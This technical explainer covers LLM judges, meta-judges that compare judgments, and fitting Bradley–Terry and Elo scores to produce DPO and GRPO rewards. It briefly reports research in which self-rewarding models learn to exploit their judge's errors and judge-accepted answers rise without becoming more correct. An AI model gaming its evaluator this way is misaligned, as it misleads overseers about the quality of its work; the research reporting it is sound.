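# Scoring Sampled LLM Judgments with Elo and Bradley–Terry Models to Produce Reward Signals

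## LLM judges, repeated judgments and the rewards made from them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates text, usually another model's answer. It receives a question, an answer and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, which is a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to the shortcomings of two older methods. Human experts read closely, but they cost a lot and do not always agree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU cost little, but they mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference text, and they do badly on stories and other open-ended writing. An LLM judge can read the whole answer and still work at scale.

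Developers also use these verdicts in training as reward signals, the numbers or preferences that a training algorithm uses to make some outputs more likely than others. More recently, researchers have used the same idea to train the judge itself. A model writes several evaluations of one answer, a second judging step compares them in pairs, and a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the wins and losses into a reward score for each evaluation.

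In an invented example, a user asks a model why the Earth has seasons. The model answers that the Earth's axis is tilted, so the northern half faces the Sun more directly in June, and adds that the Earth is also closest to the Sun in June. A judge grades this answer on the five-point rubric from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which adds points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. On one run, the judge writes that the answer names the right cause and explains it clearly, and gives it 5. On a second run with the same prompt, it writes that the tilt is right but that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, so the last sentence would mislead the user, and gives it 3. The reasoning and score from each run together form one judgment. The second judgment is better than the first because it identifies a real error.

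### Why one judge gives different judgments

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. An early draw can affect everything after it, including the score, which comes after the reasoning. For example, a judgment that happens to open by checking facts is more likely to identify the January error than one that opens by praising the answer's clarity.

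Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much a judge's written reasoning determines its score. They had GPT-4o grade single answers from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The standard deviation of the model's probabilities over possible scores was about 10% of the scale without written reasoning and about 4% with it. They attribute the drop to the model committing to one line of argument, which then determines the score. If they are right, much of the judge's uncertainty appears as variation between complete judgments, and measuring it requires sampling several.

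LLM judges often give different verdicts when they repeat a judgment. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each on the same material. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie, the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Turning off random sampling makes a judge repeatable but no more accurate. On SummaC, which tests whether summaries stay true to their source articles, Qwen3 scored 79.2% with sampling off, 79.4% on an average single run with sampling on, and 80.6% when the verdicts from three runs were combined by vote. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 were 58.4%, 59.1% and 61.4%.

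Averaging scores works on the same principle as voting. For a given answer, the judge, prompt and temperature together define a probability distribution over scores, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $k$ independent judgments has the same mean but variance $\sigma^2/k$. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 and must give the correct one a strictly higher score than the others. Averaging eight scores per answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. Ties counted as errors and fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%, so a good part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. The tie-breaking is informative, though, since Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o's most likely scores for two answers were equal, the mean score still picked the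 better answer about 72% of the time.

An LLM judge's scores vary more for some answers than for others, so it is wasteful to judge every answer the same number of times. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) first samples all answers equally to estimate the variance of each one's scores, then allocates the remaining queries based on those estimates.

The average of repeated judgments estimates the judge's expected score, which may not be the right score. Suppose the judge in the seasons example misses the January error 70% of the time and gives 5, and catches it 30% of the time and gives 3. Its expected score is 4.4. A single judgment has a standard deviation of 0.92, and an average of eleven has a standard deviation of 0.28. More sampling brings the average closer to 4.4, even if a careful grader would give 3. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), in which two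 small judges score every answer three times, measures the stability of the scores separately from their agreement with human ratings.

The average also doesn't show which judgment is better. The mean of 5 and 3 is 4, which is a usable reward for the answer, but it gives the judgment that found the error no credit over the one that missed it. Picking the judgment closest to the average would not solve this. The judge above averages about 4.4, so this rule would pick the judgments that scored the answer 5 and missed the error.

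### The meta-judge

A meta-judge is a language model that evaluates judgments. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, describe meta-judges as "judges of judges". A meta-judge receives the question and answer that the judge saw, plus what the judge wrote about them. Some of the systems in their survey score each judgment and discard those below a threshold, while others compare judgments in pairs. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is an early pairwise experiment. Its prompt contains the question, the answer, the rubric and two judgments, and the meta-judge is instructed to explain which judgment applies the rubric more accurately before it names a winner.

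There are decent reasons to compare judgments in pairs rather than score each one alone. Gu and colleagues report that LLM verdicts match human ones more closely when the model compares two items than when it scores them one by one, although their evidence concerns answers and may not fully apply to judgments. Scoring on a coarse scale would also bring back the ties that averaging was meant to remove. Finally, two judgments of the same answer are nearly identical except where they disagree, so the meta-judge can focus on that difference. In the seasons example, it mainly has to decide whether the Earth is closest to the Sun in June or in January, which is a narrower task than rating a judgment from 1 to 5.

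Comparing judgments in pairs takes more work, since eleven judgments form 55 pairs. Each comparison also yields a winner rather than a number, so a statistical model is needed to convert the results into scores. Silva and colleagues also list as drawbacks sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and biases that the judge and the meta-judge share.

With a meta-judge in place, "score" can refer to an answer, a judgment or a judge model. The 5 and the 3 in the example are scores for the answer about seasons. The meta-judge's comparisons lead to scores for the judgments, and the judgment that gave 3 should score higher than the one that gave 5. The 81.5% that Lail and Markham report is a score for a judge model under one procedure, and they needed 1,753 questions with known best answers to compute it. A developer can use such a figure to decide which judge to use. Training a judge, however, requires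 choosing which of its eleven judgments on one question to imitate, and the figure can't be used to make that choice.

### What training needs from a score

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a training method, DPO for short, that needs only a prompt $x$, a chosen output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$. For each such triple, training reduces the loss

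$$\ln\left(1 + e^{h(y_l) - h(y_w)}\right), \qquad h(y) = \beta\left[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy from the start of training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model near that reference. The quantity $h(y)$ is positive when the model gives an output a higher probability than the reference does, and the loss falls as $h(y_w)$ rises above $h(y_l)$. The update makes the chosen output more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it is largest when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. When a judge is trained this way, $x$ is the grading prompt with the question and answer in it, $y_w$ is the judgment that caught the January error and $y_l$ is the one that missed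 it. Scores are used only to select the pair, typically the highest and lowest in the set, and do not appear in the formula, so a pair with a small score gap counts as much as one with a large gap. If the scores are noisy, the highest and lowest are also the most likely to be partly due to luck.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses every item instead of two. The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

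$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Outputs above the group's average become more likely and outputs below it less likely. The reward can come straight from a judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge decides whether an output meets a criterion in a rubric, and the output earns that criterion's weight if it does. Only the relative values of the rewards matter. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and these stay the same if every reward is raised by a thousand or multiplied by a hundred. This suits scores from pairwise comparisons, which have no natural zero.

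The drawback of this property is that four judgments of almost equal quality can produce as strong an update as four very different ones. Rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, for example, give exactly the same advantages as before. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly points out that when nearly all outputs for a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow. *RePO* (2025) notes that when all the rewards are equal, the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

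### Self-rewarding training and its ceiling

In January 2024 Yuan and colleagues used one model to both write answers and judge them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new question and scored each answer three times, and the average score became the answer's reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a DPO pair, and the improved model repeated the process. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The average length of the answers also more than doubled, and since automatic judges tend to favour long answers, some of that rise may not reflect better quality.

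The model's judging improved much less. Over the same rounds, the share of answer pairs it ranked the way people had rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, with no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. The initial examples of judging had a much larger effect, raising the share to 78.7% from 65.1% for a model trained without them.

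*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* identifies this as the method's weak point, because training that targets only the answers can soon run out of useful feedback or teach the model to exploit its judge's mistakes. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) later compared two versions of their self-training loop, one with a frozen judge and one whose judge kept learning. Both versions improved together for about three rounds. Then the frozen-judge version levelled off, while the other kept improving through the tenth round and finished 1.7 points higher on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points higher on open-ended ones. The likely mechanism is easy to see in GRPO, where the differences between the answers' rewards are mostly noise once the judge can no longer tell the answers apart.

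That result supports training the judge, but it does not show that a judge can improve by grading its own judgments. The judge in *J-Zero* is a classifier that outputs a number and writes no reasoning. Chu and colleagues also kept its training labels independent of its own scores by labelling one answer as better according to how the system had produced it, for instance by solving a problem in parts instead of in one go. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, places self-rewarding methods between human evaluation and rewards that involve no human evaluation, and holds that their position depends on what evidence the evaluator's judgments are still based on.

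Without such an anchor, scores can rise without the answers improving. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, with written reasoning suppressed to keep accuracy low. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

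When the same model serves as both judge and meta-judge, it has the same gaps in knowledge in both roles. A meta-judge that has not learned when the Earth is closest to the Sun has no good basis for choosing the judgment that gave 3, and may well choose the one that confidently gave 5. It may also favor higher scores whatever the case. When two judgments in the *Meta-Rewarding* experiment gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher-scoring one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. A meta-judge like that would almost always choose the judgment that missed the January error, and the ratings computed from its choices would look as orderly as any others. A judgment's high rating may therefore reflect the meta-judge's preference for higher scores rather than the judgment's accuracy.

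## How wins between judgments become one score for each

Each rating is computed from a table of wins called the battle matrix, $B$. The meta-judge compares two judgments of the same answer twice, switching which one is shown first, and each comparison is a battle. The entry $B_{mn}$ is the total weight of judgment $m$'s wins over judgment $n$. Every battle here has a weight of 1, so $B_{mn}$ is the number of times $m$ beat $n$.

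The Bradley–Terry model turns this table into scores. It assumes that each judgment has a single score $\varepsilon$, and that the chance of $m$ beating $n$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(m \text{ beats } n) = \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two judgments' scores into the probability that one beats the other. Two judgments with equal scores each win half the time. A judgment ahead by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one ahead by 3 wins 95% of the time. The difference therefore measures how reliably the meta-judge prefers one judgment to the other, not how much better that judgment is. If the meta-judge always notices a small arithmetic slip, the judgment with the slip will lose nearly every battle and end up far behind an otherwise identical one.

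*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952, and collects about two dozen ways to derive it. The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution and usually gives very similar results.

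Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed battles most likely. If the battles are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per battle, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$L(\varepsilon) = \sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \ln \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n).$$

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* maximizes this function, with up to eleven judgments of each answer. The assumption that battles are independent is questionable here, because the two battles between each pair of judgments involve the same two texts and the same meta-judge.

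### Expected wins equal observed wins

At the maximum, the derivative of $L$ with respect to every score is zero. The derivative of $\ln \sigma(x)$ is $1 - \sigma(x)$, so each win of $m$ over $n$ contributes $1 - \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$ and each loss contributes $-\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$. Let $W_m$ be the total number of battles that $m$ won, and let $N_{mn} = B_{mn} + B_{nm}$ be the number of battles between $m$ and $n$. The contributions then add up to

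$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varepsilon_m} = W_m - \sum_{n \neq m} N_{mn}\, \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n).$$

The sum on the right is the number of wins that the model predicts for $m$, given its opponents. Setting the derivative to zero gives one condition per judgment:

$$W_m = \sum_{n \neq m} N_{mn}\, \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n).$$

The scores must make each judgment's expected wins equal its observed wins. If a judgment has won more often than its score predicts, a higher score would fit the results better.

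Hamilton and colleagues discuss an argument for treating this condition as a requirement in its own right, that results alone give no reason to think a team should have won more games than it did. They also point out the argument's weakness, that a finite number of games always involves some luck. The plain fit doesn't correct for luck, so a judgment gets full credit for a battle it won by chance.

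### Three judgments and six battles

Suppose a judge has produced three judgments of the answer about the seasons. Judgment A gives it a 3 and points out that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January. Judgment B gives it a 4 and calls the last sentence doubtful without saying why. Judgment C gives it a 5 and misses the error. The meta-judge picks A over B and B over C in both orders. When it compares A with C, it picks whichever comes first, so each wins once and the battle is split.

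| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |

If A and C trade places and every result flips, the table stays the same. B's score must therefore lie exactly halfway between the other two, so the scores are $s$, 0 and $-s$ for some number $s$. The condition for A is

$$2\sigma(s) + 2\sigma(2s) = 3.$$

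With $x = e^s$ this becomes $x^3 - x^2 - x - 3 = 0$, whose only positive solution is $x \approx 2.130$, so $s = \ln x \approx 0.756$. The scores are +0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C. A's condition holds because $\sigma(0.756) = 0.6805$ and $\sigma(1.513) = 0.8195$, and twice their sum is 3.000. For C, the expected wins are $2 \times 0.3195 + 2 \times 0.1805 = 1.000$.

Many papers report such scores on the Elo scale from chess. Multiplying a Bradley–Terry score by $400/\ln 10$, or about 173.7, converts it to this scale, so the three judgments' scores become +131, 0 and −131. A 400-point lead then means odds of ten to one. Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, use this scale to rate language models that set programming puzzles for each other, and they note that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time and a lead of 400 points about 91%. The term is sometimes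 used loosely, though, and the "Elo scores" in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* come straight from the formula above, without the multiplication.

The fitted scores match each judgment's total wins, but not the result of each pair. A and C split their battles, yet the scores give A an 82% chance of beating C. They give A only a 68% chance of beating B, although A won both times. The scores would be the same if A had beaten C twice and the other two pairs had split, because the totals would still be 3, 2 and 1. Flipping three results turns one table into the other: a win of A over B, a win of B over C and the win of C over A. Hamilton and colleagues use this kind of swap to show that Bradley–Terry is the only model of its type in which the win totals contain all the information about the scores.

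This simple method loses some patterns in the preferences. If the meta-judge always preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each judgment would have two wins and all three would get the same score, just as if the meta-judge had no preferences. No set of scores can represent such a cycle, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, using the example of rock–paper–scissors.

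### Computing the scores

Only differences between scores appear in $L$, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. To get definite numbers, one can make the scores average zero, as above, or hold one of them at a chosen value. Apart from this common shift, $L$ has at most one maximum. If the scores move in a direction $v$, so that judgment $m$ changes at rate $v_m$, the second derivative of $L$ is

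$$-\sum_{m<n} N_{mn}\, p_{mn}(1 - p_{mn})(v_m - v_n)^2, \qquad p_{mn} = \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n).$$

This is never positive, so the function is concave and an algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. It is zero only if $v_m = v_n$ for every pair that has met in battle. If the battles link all the judgments, directly or through others, that can happen only when every score moves by the same amount.

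Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, analyses a simple method whose updates go back to Zermelo. It works with the strengths $\pi_m = e^{\varepsilon_m}$, in terms of which the chance that $m$ beats $n$ is $\pi_m/(\pi_m + \pi_n)$ and

$$L = \sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\left[\ln \pi_m - \ln(\pi_m + \pi_n)\right].$$

The second logarithm is awkward because it ties two strengths together. Each step of the algorithm replaces it with its tangent line at the current strengths. A logarithm never rises above its tangent, so the replacement produces a function that never exceeds $L$ and touches it at the current strengths. Whatever increases this lower function must then increase $L$ too. The lower function has a separate term for each strength, and maximizing each term gives the update

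$$\pi_m^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_m}{\sum_{n \neq m} N_{mn}/(\pi_m + \pi_n)}.$$

The name minorization–maximization, or MM, refers to these two stages of building a lower function and then maximizing it.

In the example, every strength can start at 1. Each denominator is then $2/2 + 2/2 = 2$, so the new strengths are 3/2, 2/2 and 1/2. Taking logarithms and shifting the average to zero gives scores of 0.50, 0.10 and −0.60. A second pass gives 0.64, 0.07 and −0.71, and a third gives 0.70, 0.04 and −0.74. A's score then approaches 0.756, and each pass roughly halves the remaining distance.

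That is slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) rearranges the same condition into an update that reaches the same answer over a hundred times faster on some data. For a handful of items, Newman says the fastest method is usually Newton's, which uses the second derivatives to decide how far to move. Starting from zero, Newton's method puts A at 0.667, then 0.753, then 0.756. Each step requires solving a set of linear equations with one fewer unknown than there are judgments. This takes little computation for eleven judgments, but the computation grows with the cube of their number. Newton's method can also overshoot. When Hunter fitted a version of the model to the results of 36 car races among 83 drivers, plain Newton steps did not work well, so he took an MM step whenever a Newton step failed to improve the fit.

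Ordinary logistic regression software can also compute the scores. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to rank language models by researchers' votes on the models' answers to scientific questions. Each vote becomes one row of data, with +1 in the column for the model shown first, −1 in the column for the model shown second and 0 everywhere else.

### What the fit adds to a count of wins

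In a balanced round robin, where every judgment meets every other the same number of times, ranking by score always agrees with ranking by number of wins, provided that all battles have equal weight. Suppose $\varepsilon_m > \varepsilon_k$. Then $m$ has a better chance than $k$ of beating any other judgment, and a better than even chance of beating $k$ itself. So $m$ has more expected wins than $k$, and since expected wins equal observed wins, it also won more battles. Someone who needs only the best and worst judgments could count wins instead of fitting the model.

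The model also determines how far apart the scores are. Suppose a judgment has been in 20 battles against ten equally good opponents. With 10 wins, its score equals theirs, and with 11 it is ahead by $\ln(11/9) = 0.20$. With 18 wins it is ahead by $\ln(18/2) = 2.20$, and with 19 by $\ln(19/1) = 2.94$. The extra win raises the score nearly four times as much in the second case because the lead is the logarithm of the odds of winning, which rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1.

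The model can also handle missing or uneven battles, which arise when the meta-judge's reply names no clear winner, or when a full round robin would cost too much. Suppose judgment D meets only A, judgment E meets only C, and D and E each win one battle and lose one. The condition for D is $2\sigma(\varepsilon_D - \varepsilon_A) = 1$, so D gets the same score as A, +0.76. Likewise, E gets C's score of −0.76, and the scores of A, B and C do not change. Counting wins would have ranked D and E equally, even though D split its battles with the best judgment and E with the worst.

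Researchers record battles without a clear winner in different ways. Henniger and Poesia count a draw as half a win for each side, which treats it as evidence that the two are about equal and pulls their scores together. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds nothing to the battle matrix for a tie or an unreadable reply, so only other battles determine the pair's scores. Fang and colleagues note that the standard analysis assumes the choice of which items to compare doesn't depend on their quality. That assumption fails if the meta-judge tends to produce unreadable replies about long, careful judgments.

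### When no finite score exists

If A had won both its battles with C instead of splitting them, it would have four wins in four battles. Its expected wins must also equal four, which requires a 100% chance of beating both B and C, and no finite score gives that. Raising A's score always improves the fit slightly, so the maximum-likelihood score of an unbeaten judgment is infinite. The score of a judgment that loses every battle is minus infinity for the same reason.

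The general condition comes from Zermelo and from Lester Ford, who proved it in 1957. Finite scores exist only if the judgments cannot be divided into two groups such that one group never loses to the other. Suppose the judgments in group G have beaten those in group H at least once and never lost to them. Raising every score in G by the same amount does not change the win probabilities within either group but makes every win of G over H more likely, so $L$ keeps rising and never reaches a maximum. If the two groups have never met, nothing determines their relative scores. When no such division exists, Hunter shows that the maximum exists and is unique, and that MM reaches it from any starting point.

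Large tournaments usually meet the condition, but a tournament of about ten judgments often does not. Suppose the best of eleven judgments has a 90% chance of beating each of the other ten. If the two orders of a pair always give the same winner, it wins all its battles with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. With a 95% chance against each, the probability is 60%. If the two orders are independent, it has to win 20 battles, and the probabilities fall to 12% and 36%. The worst judgment has a similar chance of losing all its battles, and either outcome rules out a finite fit.

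A more consistent meta-judge makes diverging scores more likely. If a meta-judge ranks eleven judgments from best to worst and applies the ranking without error, every judgment always beats the ones below it, so all ten gaps between neighboring scores are infinite. The scores in the three-judgment example are finite only because C won one battle against A, and it won that battle because it was shown first.

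Newman shows that Zermelo's update would need infinitely many passes to reach the correct, infinite value for an unbeaten item. A program that stops after a fixed number of passes, or when the changes become small, reports whatever large number it has reached by then, so its output may not show that the correct value is infinite.

### Penalties and priors

The usual remedy is to penalize extreme scores. An L2 penalty subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_m \varepsilon_m^2$ from $L$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength, and the condition at the maximum becomes

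$$W_m - \sum_{n \neq m} N_{mn}\, \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n) = \lambda\, \varepsilon_m.$$

A judgment with a positive score now has slightly fewer expected wins than observed wins, so an unbeaten judgment can have a finite score. The penalty also fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every score. Observed and expected wins both add up to the total number of battles, so summing the condition over all judgments gives $\lambda \sum_m \varepsilon_m = 0$, and the scores average zero.

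In Bayesian terms, this penalty corresponds to a normal prior on the scores with variance $1/\lambda$. Newman prefers a logistic prior, under which, before any battles, each judgment's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its density is $\sigma(\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\varepsilon)$, which equals the likelihood of one win and one loss against an opponent with score 0, so the prior acts like two extra battles per judgment. In the original example it shrinks the scores from ±0.76 to ±0.53. If A beats both others twice and B beats C twice, it gives ±1.29, whereas the plain fit gives infinite scores.

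The score of an unbeaten judgment depends heavily on the penalty. With the same six one-sided results, A scores 0.88 under an L2 penalty with $\lambda = 1$, 2.21 with $\lambda = 0.1$, and 3.93 with $\lambda = 0.01$. The battles put A first, but the choice of $\lambda$ determines the size of its lead. A very weak penalty is also slow to fit with MM. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the prior gets flatter.

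How much this matters depends on the training method. DPO needs only a chosen and a rejected judgment. In a balanced round robin, the unbeaten judgment has the most wins and is chosen with any penalty or none. Problems arise only in special cases, such as when two judgments have won all their other battles and the meta-judge gave no clear verdict between them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* breaks ties in score at random.

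The penalty matters more when the scores are used as numerical rewards, because GRPO ignores their overall scale but keeps their relative spacing. Suppose a fourth judgment beats A, B and C in every battle, while those three have the same results among themselves as before. As the penalty weakens, the fourth judgment's score moves away from the rest. Its GRPO advantage approaches 1.73, and the advantages of A, B and C all approach −0.58. In the limit, GRPO discourages A, which found the January error, as strongly as C, which missed it. A stronger penalty keeps their advantages apart, so choosing $\lambda$ is part of designing the reward.

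### Online Elo

The method that chess federations made famous does not fit all the results at once. It updates two ratings after each game. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, write the rule as follows, for ratings $x$ on the natural scale, when $i$ beats $j$:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \eta\, \sigma(x_j - x_i), \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j - \eta\, \sigma(x_j - x_i).$$

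The winner's score rises by a fixed step size $\eta$ times the probability that the model had given to the opposite result, and the loser's score falls by the same amount. A win over a much weaker opponent therefore changes the scores much less than an upset does.

Online Elo is a form of stochastic gradient ascent on the log-likelihood that the fit maximizes. Each update follows the gradient of one battle's term, $\ln \sigma(x_i - x_j)$, whose derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $\sigma(x_j - x_i)$. Unlike the fitted scores, Elo ratings never settle, because the step size never shrinks, and recent battles count for more than old ones.

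The order of the battles therefore affects the result. With $\eta = 0.2$ and all ratings starting at zero, suppose the six battles of the example come in this order: A's two wins over B, B's two wins over C, A's win over C, and C's win over A. The final ratings for A, B and C are 0.14, 0.02 and −0.16. In the reverse order they are 0.22, −0.02 and −0.20. The ranking is the same, but A's lead over B nearly doubles from 0.13 to 0.23. Both results also fall well short of ±0.76 because six small updates move the ratings only a little.

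Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that the expected values of Elo ratings generally differ from the true scores, even in the long run. They also show that averaging the ratings over time, excluding an initial period, gives good estimates, with an error that shrinks as the step size decreases and the number of games increases. This method is practical for players whose results arrive over many years. In a set of judgments, however, all the battles are available before scoring starts and the judgments do not change, so there is little reason to accept scores that depend on the order of the battles. Zhao and colleagues chose the Bradley–Terry fit over online Elo partly to avoid this dependence.

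### How precise the scores are

The more sharply $L$ curves at its maximum, the more precisely the battles determine the scores. If $L$ falls steeply on either side, only a narrow range of scores fits well. Each pair contributes $N_{mn}\, p_{mn}(1 - p_{mn})$ to the curvature. This is 0.25 per battle for an even pair and about 0.05 when one side wins 95% of the time, so battles with a predictable winner provide little information about the exact gap between scores. To get standard errors, one negates the matrix of second derivatives, holds one score fixed to remove the common shift, and inverts the matrix, which gives approximate variances and covariances of the scores.

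In the three-judgment example, A leads C by 1.51 with a standard error of 1.40, and leads B by 0.76 with a standard error of 1.28. Six battles are too few to tell these judgments apart. With eleven judgments of similar quality and two battles per pair, the difference between any two scores has a standard error of 0.60, or about 105 Elo points. Even a gap of two standard errors, which corresponds to winning 77% of the time, would be hard to tell from luck. If both orders of a pair always give the same result, the second battle adds no information and the standard error rises to 0.85. Public leaderboards that use the same statistical model have far more data. On average, each of the 47 language models in *SciArena* took part in almost 900 comparisons, while each judgment in a tournament of eleven has 20 battles.

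Hunter advises caution with these standard errors. An item can always win or lose everything by chance and get an infinite score, so the true standard deviation of the estimate isn't finite, even when the formula gives a finite value. The common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed battles with repeats allowed, refits the scores, and measures how much they vary. The bootstrap also has trouble with small tournaments. C's only win is one of six battles, and a resample of six leaves it out 33% of the time, so at least that share of the bootstrap samples has no finite fit.

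This may be slightly visible even in larger tournaments. Henniger and Poesia ran 918 puzzle duels among 18 language models and computed bootstrap intervals for their ratings. The top model, GPT-5.4, is rated 1746, with an interval from 118 points below that to 213 above. The bottom model, GPT-4o, is rated 135, with an interval from 251 points below to only 3 above. Both intervals extend further away from the other models' ratings than toward them, as one would expect when a few more wins or losses in a sample bring a model close to winning or losing every duel.

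Neither method tests the meta-judge itself. A small standard error means only that more battles with the same meta-judge would probably produce similar scores.

### Scores from different prompts

Each answer has its own tournament, in which its judgments are compared only with each other. All the scores in a tournament can be shifted by the same amount, so each tournament has its own arbitrary zero, and scores from different tournaments cannot be compared. Suppose all the judgments of the seasons answer are excellent and all the judgments of an answer about tax law are poor. If both sets of scores average zero, the best judgment in each might score +0.76, even though the best one about tax law may be worse than the worst one about the seasons.

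Comparing scores from different tournaments would require a link between the tournaments. Henniger and Poesia have one because they compare the same 18 models with each other repeatedly. They set the rating of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to 1000, and all other ratings and their intervals are relative to it. Fang and colleagues describe another kind of link, in the reward models that developers train on people's preferences between answers. These models also learn from comparisons within separate prompts, but a single function computes every score from the text, so all the comparisons shape that function. Free-standing scores for individual judgments have neither link.

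DPO and GRPO do not need a scale shared across tournaments, since both compare judgments only within a single tournament. Pooling scores across tournaments is more likely to cause mistakes, for example when someone keeps every judgment above +1 from thousands of tournaments as training data. That rule selects judgments that stood out from the others in their tournament, including mediocre ones that were compared with terrible ones, and it skips questions on which all the judgments were good.

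The average score cannot track progress during training either. If a judge improves from one round to the next, all of its judgments of an answer may get better together, but their scores will still average zero. Including the same reference judgment for each answer in every round's tournament would give a fixed point of comparison. The new judgments' lead over the reference could then grow from round to round, at least when measured by a meta-judge that stays the same.

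## What weighting a battle does to the score

Every battle so far has had a weight of 1. With weight $w$, a win of $m$ over $n$ contributes $w \ln \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$ to the log-likelihood, so it has the same effect on the scores as $w$ identical wins. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the plain fit unchanged. Researchers use weights to correct for position bias, to record how strongly a judge prefers one item, and to give reliable judges more influence.

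### Position weights

An LLM that compares two texts often favors the one in a particular position. Besides comparing each pair of judgments in both orders, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives each win a weight that depends on the winner's position:

$$\omega_1 = \frac{\text{second-position wins}}{\text{all wins}}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{\text{first-position wins}}{\text{all wins}}.$$

A judgment that wins from the first position gets $\omega_1$, and one that wins from the second gets $\omega_2$:

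$$B_{mn} = \omega_1\,[m \text{ wins when } m \text{ comes first}] + \omega_2\,[m \text{ wins when } m \text{ comes second}].$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. If 60% of all wins go to the first position, then $\omega_1 = 0.4$ and $\omega_2 = 0.6$. The weights are meant to make a win from the favored position count for less, since the position may have helped produce it.

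The weights have a different effect from the one intended, because comparing each pair in both orders already prevents either side from gaining an advantage from its position. If $m$ beats $n$ in both orders, it gets $\omega_1 + \omega_2 = 1$, whatever the two weights are. In a split battle, $m$ and $n$ each get $\omega_1$ if the first position wins both times, and each get $\omega_2$ if the second position does.

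The weights change how much a split battle counts. Equal wins on both sides pull two scores together, and the pull is proportional to the weight. With $\omega_1 = 0.4$, a split in which the first position wins both times has a total weight of 0.8, and one in which the second position wins both times has a total weight of 1.2. A pair with a consistent winner has a total weight of 1.

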